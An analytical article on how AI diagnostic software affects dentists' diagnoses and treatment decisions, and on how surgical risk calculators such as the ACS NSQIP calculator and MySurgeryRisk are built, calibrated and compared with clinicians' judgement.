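Software doesn't always push dentists towards treatment. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (2025), Pul, Tichy and colleagues tested a later version of dentalXrai Pro on a different problem, periapical radiolucencies. These are dark areas around the tip of a root, which may mean that infection has spread from the tooth into the bone. Dentists usually respond with root canal treatment.

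Fifteen dentists in Germany and 15 in Turkey each read 50 panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in one image. They drew slips to decide which images to read with the software. For every tooth, they recorded whether they saw a dark area, how confident they were, and whether they would do nothing further, order more tests or treat the root. The reference standard was better than in Berlin because every patient had also had a cone-beam CT scan within a week of the X-ray. Two experts read the scans and found disease in 106 of 1,251 teeth.

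With the software, dentists wrongly diagnosed disease in 345 healthy teeth (2.0%), down from 746 (4.3%). They found 46% of the diseased teeth with or without it. Many of the lesions are hard or impossible to see on a panoramic X-ray, and marking the image doesn't add detail that the X-ray failed to capture.

The overall figure hides a difference between younger and older dentists.

| Experience | Diseased teeth found without software | With software | Healthy teeth wrongly diagnosed without software | With software |
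|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less (17 dentists) | 44.0% | 49.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 11–15 years (6 dentists) | 46.9% | 42.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| More than 15 years (7 dentists) | 50.8% | 41.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

The most experienced dentists found more disease than their less experienced colleagues when working without the software, but less when working with it. They may have dropped diagnoses where the software marked nothing. A dentist who diagnoses a lesion only when she suspects it and the software marks it will raise fewer false alarms, but she will miss every lesion the software misses. In an earlier test, the software had found only 65% of these lesions. Seven dentists are too few for a firm conclusion, though the fall in the share of disease they found was statistically significant.

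According to the abstract, the software "shifted treatment decisions toward more conservative approaches". The evidence for this is weak. Dentists chose to wait in 23.0% of cases with the software and 20.7% without it, and chose root treatment in 26.8% with it and 29.0% without it. In a simple test, the chance of a difference at least this large, if the software had no effect, was 26.5%. A more elaborate analysis gave 6.2%, still above the usual 5% limit, and only one other model in the paper gave a figure just below it.

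However, comparing the percentages may understate the change. They appear to cover only teeth that the dentists diagnosed as diseased, because otherwise the share left alone would be far higher. The dentists made 1,450 such diagnoses without the software and 1,095 with it. If the percentages apply to those teeth, the number of root treatments the dentists recommended fell from about 420 to about 290. Most of that fall would come from healthy teeth that the dentists no longer diagnosed as diseased when they used the software, which is a good result even if their treatment habits stayed the same.

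Pul and colleagues explain the contrast with Berlin in much the same way. Software for decay tends to make dentists find more decay, while the software in Munich led them to make fewer diagnoses. In both trials the number of treatments rose or fell with the number of diagnoses, and in Berlin the dentists also became more willing to drill. Schwendicke was also an author of the Munich study, and its main result is favorable to his company.

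### Predicting pulp exposure in Copenhagen

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested whether dental students would use a software prediction that drilling out deep decay would or would not expose the pulp. The cases came from an earlier trial in which dentists had treated the teeth, so the researchers knew that the pulp had been exposed in 68 of the 292.

The researchers scored the predictions with the F1-score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

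F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The score is the average of separate scores for "exposure" and "no exposure". Someone who always answered "no exposure" would be right 77% of the time but score only 0.43.

In *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study in which 25 students scored 0.59 alone and 0.61 when they could see the software's prediction. The software scored 0.71, so the students would have done much better by copying its prediction every time.

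The team suspected that students ignored the software because they didn't understand it. In the 2025 trial, 18 of the same students returned, and the researchers randomly chose nine for an hour of training. The training covered how the model worked, how accurate it was and where it failed, followed by practice at judging the distance between decay and pulp. The other nine watched a five-minute video.

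The trained students agreed with the software in 83% of cases and the others in 76%, a difference that chance could explain. Their F1-scores were almost identical, at 0.63 and 0.62. Ramezanzade and colleagues designed this as a small preliminary trial and calculated that a full trial would need at least 31 students in each group. A confirmed rise in agreement would be a modest achievement unless the students' predictions also became more accurate.

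The group also tried hiding the prediction. *AI-initiated second opinions* used answers students had already given to simulate software that compared its answer with a student's and called in another student when the two differed. The average F1-score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Asking two extra students about every case and taking the majority view gave only 0.61. It also needed far more work, because the software's answer differed from the student's in just 30% of readings.

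The students predicted the result of a procedure that someone else had already selected, so these studies can't show whether a warning would lead a dentist to leave some softened dentine over the pulp.

### Trials still to come

According to Dental Tribune, the April 2026 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in dental treatment planning and diagnostic decision-making* found that software helped clinicians diagnose more accurately and agree with each other more often. The reviewers could draw no conclusion about its effect on treatment decisions or treatment success, because the relevant studies were few and dissimilar and did not measure outcomes that matter to patients. Many of the reviewed studies also used old images and records.

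Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands has registered a trial that should give a clearer answer about fillings, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*. The plan is to recruit 25 practising dentists. Each will read a set of bitewings with or without software, wait a month, and then read the same set the other way. In Berlin, no dentist saw the same image twice, so the comparison was between different images. The Dutch researchers will be able to see whether a dentist changes her mind about the same tooth.

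They have also made the treatment decision their main outcome and will compare it with a reference standard. This should show whether an extra filling was a mistake, which the Berlin percentages can't show. But the dentists will still judge images, not patients. Tundra Space's *DECIDE-AI* (2025) gives June 2026 as the planned completion date. The register listed the trial as not yet recruiting, and results do not seem to be out. Another trial, listed by the website Syfrah, aims to compare the treatment decisions of 60 learners with less and more experience by May 2027.

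### Who decides what counts as a finding

The dentists in these trials earned nothing extra by choosing a filling. In ordinary practice, the dentist, the practice owner and the insurer all have money at stake, and a software company wants to keep them as customers.

The company sets the default operating threshold, though some products let the user adjust it. The version of dentalXrai Pro in the Munich trial let dentists switch between a standard mode and a high-sensitivity mode. A practice that earns money from fillings has a financial reason to prefer the more sensitive mode, and it can honestly defend that choice as a way to miss less disease.

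Figures from Pearl (2026), an American company that sells such software, show how much the definition of decay matters. Pearl ran its program on 26 million X-rays from 15 million patients and counted 6.07 decayed teeth per patient. The federal health survey, whose examiners use mirrors and probes, found 0.7. Pearl concludes that the country's cavity problem is at least 4.5 times worse than the government's figure of 21% of adults with untreated decay, which would mean about 95% of adults have it.

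X-rays show decay between teeth that examiners can't see, so some of the gap is real. Pearl points out that its counts of missing and restored teeth come close to the survey's. But a missing tooth is much easier to recognise than a faint shadow in enamel, so that agreement is little evidence that the decay count is accurate. Pearl notes that X-rays show mineral loss well before a cavity is visible. If its total includes such early lesions, many of those six teeth need fluoride or monitoring rather than a filling, and calling them "untreated" makes a dentist who is sensibly waiting look negligent.

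### Coloured X-rays and patients

The dentist can show the patient the same marks. *The Future of Dental Practice Management*, from the American Dental Association, describes dentists switching between annotations while discussing the findings with a patient. It also describes software that labels decay and other problems, along with treatment options.

Showing patients the marked X-ray can help them, because most people can't read a bitewing, and a patient who sees the dark patch can ask better questions about it. It also helps to sell treatment. In its marketing, Pearl tells dentists that faster and more accurate reading will improve "case acceptance", the share of patients who agree to a proposed treatment. A patient has no easy way to know that the software's coloured mark reflects a threshold somebody chose, or that it may be wrong. She may also take the mark for a recommendation, particularly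 if the dentist points at it while proposing a filling.

In her 2026 book *I Am Not a Robot* and on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, the American journalist Joanna Stern described a visit to a dentist who used Pearl's software. Landymore retells her account in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work*. The software showed a lot of plaque, and the dentist recommended four sessions of gum treatment costing thousands of dollars. Stern's teeth weren't bothering her, and she had never needed such treatment before. She consulted several other dentists, who thought better care at home would be enough, and she never had the treatment.

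People who worked in dental offices then told Stern that their bosses could see the software's readings in a report and would ask staff who hadn't acted on them, "Why didn't you drill it?" She concluded that practices were using the software to sell procedures, and said this was happening "almost everywhere".

Pearl's chief executive, Tanz (2026), responds in *AI in Dentistry* that the other dentists never disputed the plaque and disagreed only about what to do. He adds that dentists disagreed long before they had such software. When Pearl showed 11 X-rays to 136 dentists, they were never unanimous, and fewer than half agreed on any given problem. In *Dentistry's Trust Problem*, the company's director of clinical AI, Schuhmacher (2026), concedes that the claim about upselling "may sometimes be true" but holds the dentist responsible. She writes that Pearl's software neither diagnoses patients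 nor recommends treatment.

Tanz has a point about the disagreement. In Stern's account, the other dentists saw what the software had marked and thought it "really not that bad", which is mainly a judgement about severity. Her case is therefore more like the Berlin result, in which dentists treated real findings too aggressively, than like a false alarm.

The defence that the software only flags findings is weaker. In the same article, Tanz writes that the coloured marks make it clearer to patients "when and where treatment is needed". A mark can show this only if somebody has already decided that the finding needs treatment. According to Landymore, Pearl also promised on its website that dentists would "deliver 24 percent more care". A company that advertises more treatment as a benefit shares some responsibility if part of that treatment is unnecessary.

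Stern's evidence can't support "almost everywhere", though. She relied on one experience as a patient and an unstated number of interviews with staff, who may have spoken to her because they were unhappy. Her reporting makes it plausible that some practices use the software this way, but it doesn't show how many.

### Dental chains and insurers

Large dental companies are now installing the software in all their practices at once. PDS Health (2026), which supports more than 1,100 American practices, chose Pearl in February 2026. Zenopa's *GenSmile Rolls Out Pearl AI Across 38 UK Practices* (2026) reports a smaller rollout in Britain that June.

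In its announcement, PDS Health promises "practice-level reporting" as well as help with reading images. A company that holds both the software's marks and the treatment records can list patients who have a marked lesion but no filling, and rank practices or individual dentists by how often they treat what the software finds. PDS Health presents the reporting as a way to make diagnosis more consistent, and nothing in its announcement suggests that managers press dentists to drill.

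The same comparison could protect patients by showing which dentists overlook obvious decay and which fill teeth that the software classifies as sound. But if managers ask only about marked lesions that a dentist left alone, she has to explain every decision to monitor a lesion but never a filling. She may then start drilling lesions she would once have watched, even if nobody orders her to. The staff Stern interviewed described this kind of pressure.

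Insurers have the opposite incentive. They use software to check the X-rays that dentists send with their claims, and they save money, at least in the short run, whenever they refuse a filling. In an interview on Dentistry33, a Dr Ricci advises dentists to attach images of fractured teeth to their claims. He says the insurer's software often sends such images to a human reviewer, which makes approval more likely. This is weak evidence about how the software behaves, because he is selling SMILE Dx AI, a tool for use against insurers, and has a reason to make their software sound formidable.

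A practice and an insurer could disagree about a tooth even if they bought the same program. In the test of Denti.AI by García-Cañas and colleagues, raising the threshold from 25% to 75% removed more than 400 marks. A dentist using the lower setting would therefore see marks that an insurer using the higher one would not. The insurer could then refuse to pay for a filling even though the patient had seen a red patch on her tooth.

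Insurance claims could also help settle the argument between Stern and Pearl. The only figure in their exchange for a change in treatment is Pearl's own promise of 24% more care. A researcher could measure how the number of fillings per patient changed after practices adopted the software, and compare that with the trend in similar practices that had not adopted it. The comparison is needed because a practice that buys the software may also be hiring dentists or changing owners, and either could raise the number of fillings.

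A rise in fillings would not by itself prove overtreatment, since dentists who had been missing deep decay should fill more teeth once they can see it. Insurance claims usually record the tooth and the procedure but not the depth of the decay, so researchers would need the X-rays as well. They would also have to follow patients for several years to learn whether the extra fillings prevented root canals and extractions.

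## How risk is predicted before an operation

Surgical risk models estimate the chance of a future event, such as pneumonia in the month after a bowel operation, whereas dental software mostly marks disease already visible in an image. Hospitals can record which patients develop pneumonia, which gives the models' developers a firmer reference standard than dentists' opinions about a shadow.

### The NSQIP calculator

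The best-known surgical risk model is the American College of Surgeons' free online calculator. It draws on the college's National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), in which hospitals record patients' health before surgery and their complications afterwards. *About the ACS Risk Calculator* describes a model built from more than 5.0 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* states that the college last updated the model's parameters in April 2026, so the current version, 4.0.4, may also draw on later operations.

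The surgeon enters the 20 facts about the patient and the billing code of the planned operation. Most of the facts are simple, such as age, smoking, diabetes, heart failure, dialysis and whether the operation is an emergency. Two of them, functional status and ASA class, are judgements. Functional status records how far the patient depends on other people in daily life. The ASA class, named after the American Society of Anesthesiologists, is a clinician's overall rating of how ill the patient is. The estimate therefore includes some human judgement, which matters when researchers compare the calculator with surgeons.

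The calculator estimates the expected length of stay and the risks of various outcomes, including death, wound infection, kidney failure, a second operation and discharge to a nursing home. For a bowel operation, it also estimates the risk of a leak where the surgeon joins the two ends. All the risks cover the first 30 days because, as the college explains in *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, its hospitals record complications only for that long. The estimates therefore don't cover longer-term problems, such as being unable to climb stairs six months later.

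### From risk factors to a percentage

Earlier versions of the calculator used logistic regression, and many other risk scores still do. The formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + sum of b × x)))

Here p is the risk. Each x is a fact about the patient, such as 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker, and each b is the weight of that fact, estimated from past patients. The starting value, b0, applies to a patient whose x values are all zero. The total inside the inner brackets is the log-odds, and the rest of the formula converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

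Suppose a hypothetical patient has log-odds of −4, which is a risk of 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or 1.8%. If emergency surgery adds 0.8 to the log-odds, the risk rises to 3.9%. If heart failure adds 1.2, the same patient with heart failure alone has a risk of 5.7%. With both, the log-odds are −2 and the risk is 11.9%. Emergency surgery therefore adds about two percentage points to the risk without heart failure and about six with it.

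A basic logistic model gives each fact the same weight in every patient. If emergency surgery were exceptionally dangerous for people with heart failure, someone would have to notice this and add a term for the combination. A decision tree can learn such combinations from the data. The tree sorts patients by one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. A patient's estimated risk is the share of past patients with the same answers who had the complication.

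POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk), a phone app that Bertsimas and colleagues published in 2018, predicts a patient's risk in emergency surgery from the user's answers to a series of questions. Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022) report in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* that the app rarely needs more than ten answers and ranks patients by risk slightly better than the American College of Surgeons' calculator does.

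Other models combine many decision trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while gradient boosting builds the trees one after another, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The college has switched its calculator to gradient boosting, according to Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*. This lets the calculator pick up combinations of risk factors, but a surgeon can no longer work out by hand how much a patient's heart failure added to the predicted risk.

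### Models that use the whole health record

The 2022 version of MySurgeryRisk, the University of Florida's automated system, was a random forest with 135 inputs from the medical record. Ren and colleagues trained it on 52,117 operations at one hospital and tested it on 22,300 later ones, where its AUROC ranged from 0.78 for wound complications to 0.91 for prolonged use of a ventilator.

*MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) describes models built from 508,097 hospital stays at 14 Florida institutions, because surgeons distrusted an earlier model from a single hospital. The AUROC was 0.92 for kidney injury, 0.93 for admission to intensive care, 0.94 for use of a ventilator and 0.95 for death in hospital. The researchers call the new models highly generalizable, but they tested them on later patients from the same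 network, which is limited evidence that the models would work elsewhere. They also had to drop useful inputs, such as smoking, that the institutions did not record consistently.

Admission to intensive care depends partly on staff decisions, so a model that predicts it also learns local habits. This may be why the models did worse on patients who had minor operations but received intensive monitoring.

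MedTech Dive reports that a similar model at UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's hospital group, scored 0.945, while the college's calculator scored 0.897. The UPMC model had an advantage because its developers trained it on UPMC's own records.

An AUROC above 0.9 can also mislead a surgeon who wants to compare two patients having the same operation. In Cohen and colleagues' data, 11.84% of patients died after open repair of an abdominal aneurysm, compared with 0.11% after knee replacement. In an equal mix of the two groups, a model given only the name of the operation would have an AUROC of about 0.76, even though it would give every knee patient the same risk. When Cohen and colleagues tested the college's calculator separately within six types of operation, its average AUROC over 13 outcomes was 0.698.

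Calculators built for one operation did no better than the general calculator, averaging 0.679 in the same test. Adding specialised facts, such as the width of the pancreatic duct, brought no significant advantage over the general calculator. Cohen and colleagues think that having data from fewer patients reduced the specialised calculators' accuracy more than focusing on one operation improved it. All four researchers work for the college, which owns the general calculator, but they call the clinical difference negligible.

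The strongest practical argument for MySurgeryRisk is probably that nobody has to enter data by hand. The American College of Surgeons could remove part of that advantage by changing the terms of its own risk calculator. The terms let a hospital's record system open the calculator in a new window but forbid the hospital from building it into the system or automating it.

Most machine-learning models for predicting surgical risk are far from ready for use. Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 studies of such models, published up to August 2023, in *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*. Only 13% of the studies tested a model on data from a source other than the one used to develop it, and 90% had a high or unclear risk of bias, often because they included too few complications for the number of inputs.

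Some models also use written notes, and a large language model could in principle read all of them, including a remark that the patient gets breathless walking to the car. Any risk percentage it gave would need the same checks as other risk estimates, even if it came with a plausible explanation.

### What the calculators leave out

The surgeons and anaesthesiologists interviewed by Davidson and colleagues wanted to know whether a patient could walk around the block or climb stairs. They often had to ask the patient or family, because hospital records rarely contain reliable information on frailty, memory problems or recent weight loss. One clinician said the record system "is filled with inconsistencies" and doubted that predictions based on it would be accurate.

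In a study of 38,045 patients aged 65 or older, 42% needed a new walking aid or similar device after surgery, 38% lost some ability to look after themselves and 11% became delirious (Medical Xpress, 2019). Impaired cognition was among the strongest predictors. Adding factors like this to the standard ones improved the predictions, according to the American College of Surgeons (2019).

The college's calculator has a button for risk factors that the form doesn't cover, which raises every risk by one or two standard deviations. This correction is imprecise, because poor mobility might greatly increase the risk of pneumonia and hardly affect the risk of some other complication. The button also can't lower the estimate for a patient who is fitter than the form suggests, such as one who runs every morning. If the surgeon doesn't know the answer to a question on the form, the default is usually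 "No", so the calculator treats a patient with an undiagnosed heart problem as if they didn't have one.

The calculator doesn't include the surgeon's own results either. These are hard to use because one surgeon does too few operations of each kind. Suppose 4% of bowel joins leak and an average surgeon does 50 a year (both figures are invented). She would average two leaks a year, but would have three or more in about one year out of three by chance alone.

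In 2026, Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity to MySurgeryRisk. The predictions barely improved, which suggests that the type of operation and the surgeon's specialty had already supplied most of the same information. The surgeon's identity still became one of the most influential inputs, which the team takes as a sign that skill and experience matter. They surely do, but surgeons who take on the hardest cases will also have more complications, and the model can't separate the effect of skill from that of case difficulty.

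The calculator doesn't predict fistulas (abnormal openings that leak) or the death of transplanted tissue, both of which worry surgeons after major surgery for head and neck cancer. *Predicting complications of major head and neck oncological surgery* notes this omission and calls for a calculator designed for these patients.

### When the percentages are wrong

A risk model can lose its calibration in a new hospital. *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients* tested the ACS-NSQIP calculator on 242 older patients who had lower back surgery. The calculator predicted that 13.7% would have complications, but 43.8% did. It predicted an average stay of 5.7 days, but the actual average was 19.9 days. Care in that hospital evidently differed from care in the registry's hospitals, and staff who watch a patient for three weeks may record more complications.

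One way to correct such an error is to add a constant to every patient's log-odds in the logistic formula. Adding about 1.6 would raise the average prediction from 13.7% to roughly the observed rate, and would raise a predicted risk of 1.8% to about 8%. The hospital would need its own outcome records to find the right constant, and it would need a different one for each complication, since the calculator underestimated kidney failure and pneumonia in these patients but overestimated wound infections and deaths.

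The college's researchers have long argued that outsiders judge the calculator unfairly. In *An Examination of American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accuracy* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), they acknowledge that outside tests tend to find its performance inadequate, and Periop Leader (2017) reports that they blame the design of those tests. They are right that AUROC falls when all the patients in a test are alike. But that similarity doesn't explain a threefold error in the average risk, and a surgeon at a hospital with such an error would give patients the wrong estimate whatever its cause.

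A model can also be right on average and wrong for a particular group. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of complications, and 100 have them. If 100 of the patients belong to a group with a true risk of 20%, they account for 20 of the complications, and the other 900 patients have a risk of just under 9%. Nobody will notice the error unless they check the group separately. *Hope for the best, but prepare for the worst* found that the college's calculator underestimated complications in people having loose abdominal skin removed after massive weight loss. One likely reason is that the form doesn't ask about previous weight loss.

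Calibration also changes over time. The share of patients with wound complications rose from 14.7% to 21.6% between the training and test periods of the 2022 MySurgeryRisk study. The AUROC for these complications fell only from 0.80 to 0.78, so a team that monitored only ranking could have missed a large change in risk. In St Louis, Fritz, King and colleagues retrained their models on newer patients after the hospital changed its record system (*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, 2022). The rate of kidney injury was 6.1% in the old test data and 13.3% in the new test data. Differences in recording may explain some of that rise, but a model trained on the old rate would be miscalibrated whatever the cause.

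Two methods can rank patients about equally well on the same data but differ widely in calibration. In *Bayesian Approach Improves Efficiency of NSQIP Risk Adjustment* (2026), the college compared two methods of adjusting hospitals' results for the difficulty of their operations. Both ranked patients about equally well on 31 outcomes, but on the 15 largest models, a standard measure of miscalibration averaged 125 for one and 765 for the other.

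A better test of whether a model will work at a new hospital is to train it on data from all the available hospitals except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) uses this design with 35,702 patients from three hospitals. Three hospitals is a small sample for judging how well a model will work at others.

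### Choosing a threshold

Even a well-calibrated risk doesn't tell a surgeon what to do. If the risk of needing intensive care is 9%, should she book a bed? The answer depends on how bad it is to need a bed and not have one, compared with reserving one for nothing. Net benefit puts this comparison into a formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of patients the model correctly flags, FP the number it wrongly flags, n the total number of patients and t the operating threshold. The last part of the formula is the penalty for a false alarm. At a threshold of 9%, it is 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.1, so about ten unnecessary bookings cancel out one useful one.

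The 2026 MySurgeryRisk results provide real numbers for this example. At a threshold of 9%, the model's sensitivity for predicting intensive care was 87% and its specificity was 82%. About 99 of every 1,000 patients in the test went to intensive care. The model would correctly flag 86 of them and wrongly flag 162 others. The net benefit is 86 − 162 × 0.1, or about 70 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 70 patients who need a bed with no false alarms. Booking a bed for everyone would give a net benefit of less than 10, and booking none would give zero.

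If the hospital is short of beds and its staff think two unnecessary bookings are as bad as one missed patient, the penalty for each unnecessary booking rises to 0.5. The net benefit of the same flags for the same patients then falls to about 5. This hospital should use a threshold of about 33%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.5.

Ren and colleagues chose their thresholds by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a well-calibrated model, this method puts the threshold close to the average risk, whatever the consequences of an error. Their threshold for death in hospital was 1%, which implies that one missed death is as bad as 99 false alarms. At that setting, about 96 of every 100 flagged patients survived. That may be acceptable if the flag leads to another look at the patient's medicines, but it would be a very poor reason to cancel an operation.

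Net benefit also assumes that patients benefit from being flagged. Researchers can test this by studying care itself, as in a trial of surgeons' decisions and the use of a Danish model in bowel cancer surgery, but not by measuring a model's accuracy.

### Clinicians compared with models

Jayson Marwaha and colleagues tested surgeons' intuition at a Boston hospital by texting them just before an operation to ask whether the patient's risk of complications was lower than average, average or higher than average. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for these answers, based on 216 patients. A model using the calculator's data scored 0.83, and combining it with the surgeons' answers also gave 0.83.

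The surgeons' answers predicted complications but did not detectably improve the calculator's predictions. Surgeons may still know things the calculator lacks. A choice between three answers leaves out much of what a surgeon thinks, and 216 patients are too few to detect a small gain. Most of the surgeons also worked in trauma and emergency care, where they may barely know the patient. And the calculator's inputs already include clinicians' ratings of the patient's health.

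*Comparing clinical judgment with the MySurgeryRisk algorithm for preoperative risk assessment* (Brennan, Puri and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier pilot in which the algorithm's developers compared it with 20 physicians, using 150 cases in a simulated workflow. Across six complications, the physicians' AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 and the algorithm's from 0.73 to 0.85. The physicians' predictions of kidney injury and long stays in intensive care improved significantly after they saw the algorithm's estimates. For these two complications, the estimates contained information that the physicians lacked or hadn't used. The pilot did not test whether the physicians could have improved the model.

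In the 2022 study, surgeons assessed 100 cases, looked at the algorithm's predictions and then assessed the cases again. Even their first assessments mostly scored higher than those of the physicians in the pilot, though the pilot used different cases.

| Complication | Surgeons' AUROC before | Algorithm's AUROC | Surgeons' AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the veins | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
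| Prolonged ventilator use | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Wound complications | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prolonged intensive care | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Kidney injury | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The algorithm was significantly better than the surgeons only at predicting blood clots. If these cases were typical of the hospital, just five or six of the patients had clots, so that result is shaky. The surgeons' higher score for kidney injury could also be chance, or they may have known something useful. Seeing the algorithm's predictions had almost no effect on them. Ren and colleagues concede that the system is unlikely to help experienced surgeons who already predict well.

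Other evidence suggests that help with estimating risk might matter most for high-risk patients. *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)*, which tested a different calculator, found that surgeons' estimates became less accurate as patients' risk rose above the usual rates. An experienced surgeon may know that a patient is high-risk without knowing whether the risk is 10% or 30%.

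The largest comparison, Periop ORACLE, involved anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists rather than surgeons. They reviewed the records of patients whose operations had just begun, working from a remote control room at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. The software randomly assigned each review to be done with or without the models' predictions. The clinicians then rated the patient's risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within a week on a five-category scale from very low to very high.

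*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a trial with 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. For death, the clinicians' AUROC was 0.793 with the models' predictions and 0.780 without them. For kidney injury, it was 0.734 with them and 0.688 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The trial doesn't rule out a useful improvement, because the margins of error for both outcomes include a gain of 0.07, which its planners had set as the smallest that would matter.

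The predictions influenced the clinicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model rose from 0.62 to 0.75 for death and from 0.54 to 0.79 for kidney injury. But in earlier tests, the models alone had scored 0.91 and 0.90 for accuracy. If they did nearly as well during the trial, the clinicians would have been more accurate had they copied the models' predictions, much like the dental students in Copenhagen. Part of the clinicians' shortfall may come from converting a percentage into five categories, and the models may have done worse on the trial's patients.

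These clinicians worked from the same patient records as the models, so the trial provides little evidence about what a surgeon learns by meeting the patient. Its results suggest that when people and a model have the same information, human adjustments are as likely to make a prediction less accurate as more accurate.

Gabriel Brat, the senior researcher on the Boston study, says clinicians add value by using information that the calculator doesn't have. This is plausible, and the research on older patients shows that such information exists, but his study found no gain from adding the surgeons' opinions. A better test would ask surgeons which fact made them doubt the estimate, such as a recent fall or a forgotten appointment, and then check whether patients with that fact did worse than the model predicted.

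## Whether risk predictions change surgeons' decisions and patients' outcomes

A surgeon can accept a model's estimate of the risk and still recommend the same operation. Sacks and colleagues (2016) tested in a randomised trial whether a risk calculator changed surgeons' decisions. They gave a national sample of surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The 384 surgeons in the control group saw only the cases, while the other 395 also saw the calculator's figures. Each surgeon estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating, then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend surgery.

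| Case | Calculator's risk of operating | Surgeons' average estimate without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked blood supply to the bowel | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Blocked small bowel | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

The surgeons who saw the calculator's figures gave estimates closer to those figures than the control group did in all four cases. Their estimates also varied less. In the appendicitis case, the standard deviation was 15.2 percentage points, compared with 21.8 in the control group. But the average recommendation was 3.7 out of 5 in both groups (p = 0.76).

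The trial was probably large enough to detect a fairly small change. Assuming surgeons' average ratings had a standard deviation of one point, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points. Opposite changes are also unlikely to have cancelled out, because the estimated risk of operating was lower with the calculator in every case, so surgeons who acted on it should always have recommended more surgery.

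Sacks and colleagues describe the estimates as more accurate, but they measured accuracy against the calculator, not against real patients' outcomes. The surgeons' estimates also moved only part of the way towards the calculator's. For the blocked blood supply, the gap shrank by about half, as if the surgeons had averaged the calculator's figure with their own.

### Why the recommendations stayed the same

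One explanation is that the calculator, like MySurgeryRisk, doesn't estimate the risk of not operating. A patient whose bowel has lost its blood supply may well die without surgery, so an operation could be the right choice whether its risk is 25% or 65%.

A companion paper, *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), supports this. Surgeons were more likely to operate when they thought that not operating was riskier (a difference of 32.7 percentage points) and when they expected more benefit from surgery (18.7 points). Differences in how they saw the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions, which is a lot for a few survey questions. The paper can't show whether these perceptions came before the decisions. A surgeon who has already decided to operate may rate the risk of not operating as high because that fits the decision.

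Surgeons' recommendations can also seem to conflict with their own estimates. In *Personalized decision-making for acute cholecystitis*, Filiberto, Efron and colleagues (2022) asked 50 surgeons and trainees at one academic hospital about treating a 58-year-old man's inflamed gallbladder, either by removing it with keyhole surgery or by draining it through a tube in the skin. In the moderate version of the case, 49 were likely to recommend removal, but only 16 were in the severe version, where the man was confused, his gallbladder had burst and his kidneys were working poorly.

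The respondents' estimates don't obviously justify that change. In the severe case, 46% put the risk of a serious complication above 20% after removal, and 40% did so after drainage. They were more hopeful about recovery after removal, with 38% giving the man less than an even chance of recovering within 30 days, compared with 62% for drainage. Filiberto and colleagues conclude that surgeons decided against removal to avoid its complications, even though they believed it was better for the patient. They suggest that surgeons fear the emotional toll, damage to their reputation and lawsuits that may follow a bad result, though the survey didn't measure these fears.

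The answers do not fully support the conclusion. The highest option for complications was "more than 20%", so a surgeon who expected 25% after drainage and 60% after removal would have chosen it for both. The questions also did not include death as a separate outcome. A surgeon can still operate if drainage fails, which is a sensible reason to try drainage first in a very sick patient.

Still, the estimated risk of complications after removal was the only factor clearly associated with the recommendation. Working back from the published odds ratio, 4 of the 23 respondents who put that risk above 20% were likely to recommend removal, compared with 12 of the other 27. The American College of Surgeons' calculator estimated the risk at 9.2%. Showing surgeons this lower figure might not lead to more removals, though, because lower estimates didn't lead to more surgery in the trial by Sacks and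 colleagues. Perhaps a surgeon's estimate partly reflects a judgement already made. A surgeon who thinks the patient is too sick for an operation will give a high number, and correcting the number may not change that judgement.

Research on urologists has produced similar findings. UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior* describes a randomised experiment, presented in 2023, in which risk figures and graphics reduced the variation in surgeons' estimates but did not substantially change their recommendations. In a follow-up analysis, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, the researchers concluded that gist, the overall impression a person takes from a number (such as "this operation is dangerous"), mattered more than the number itself.

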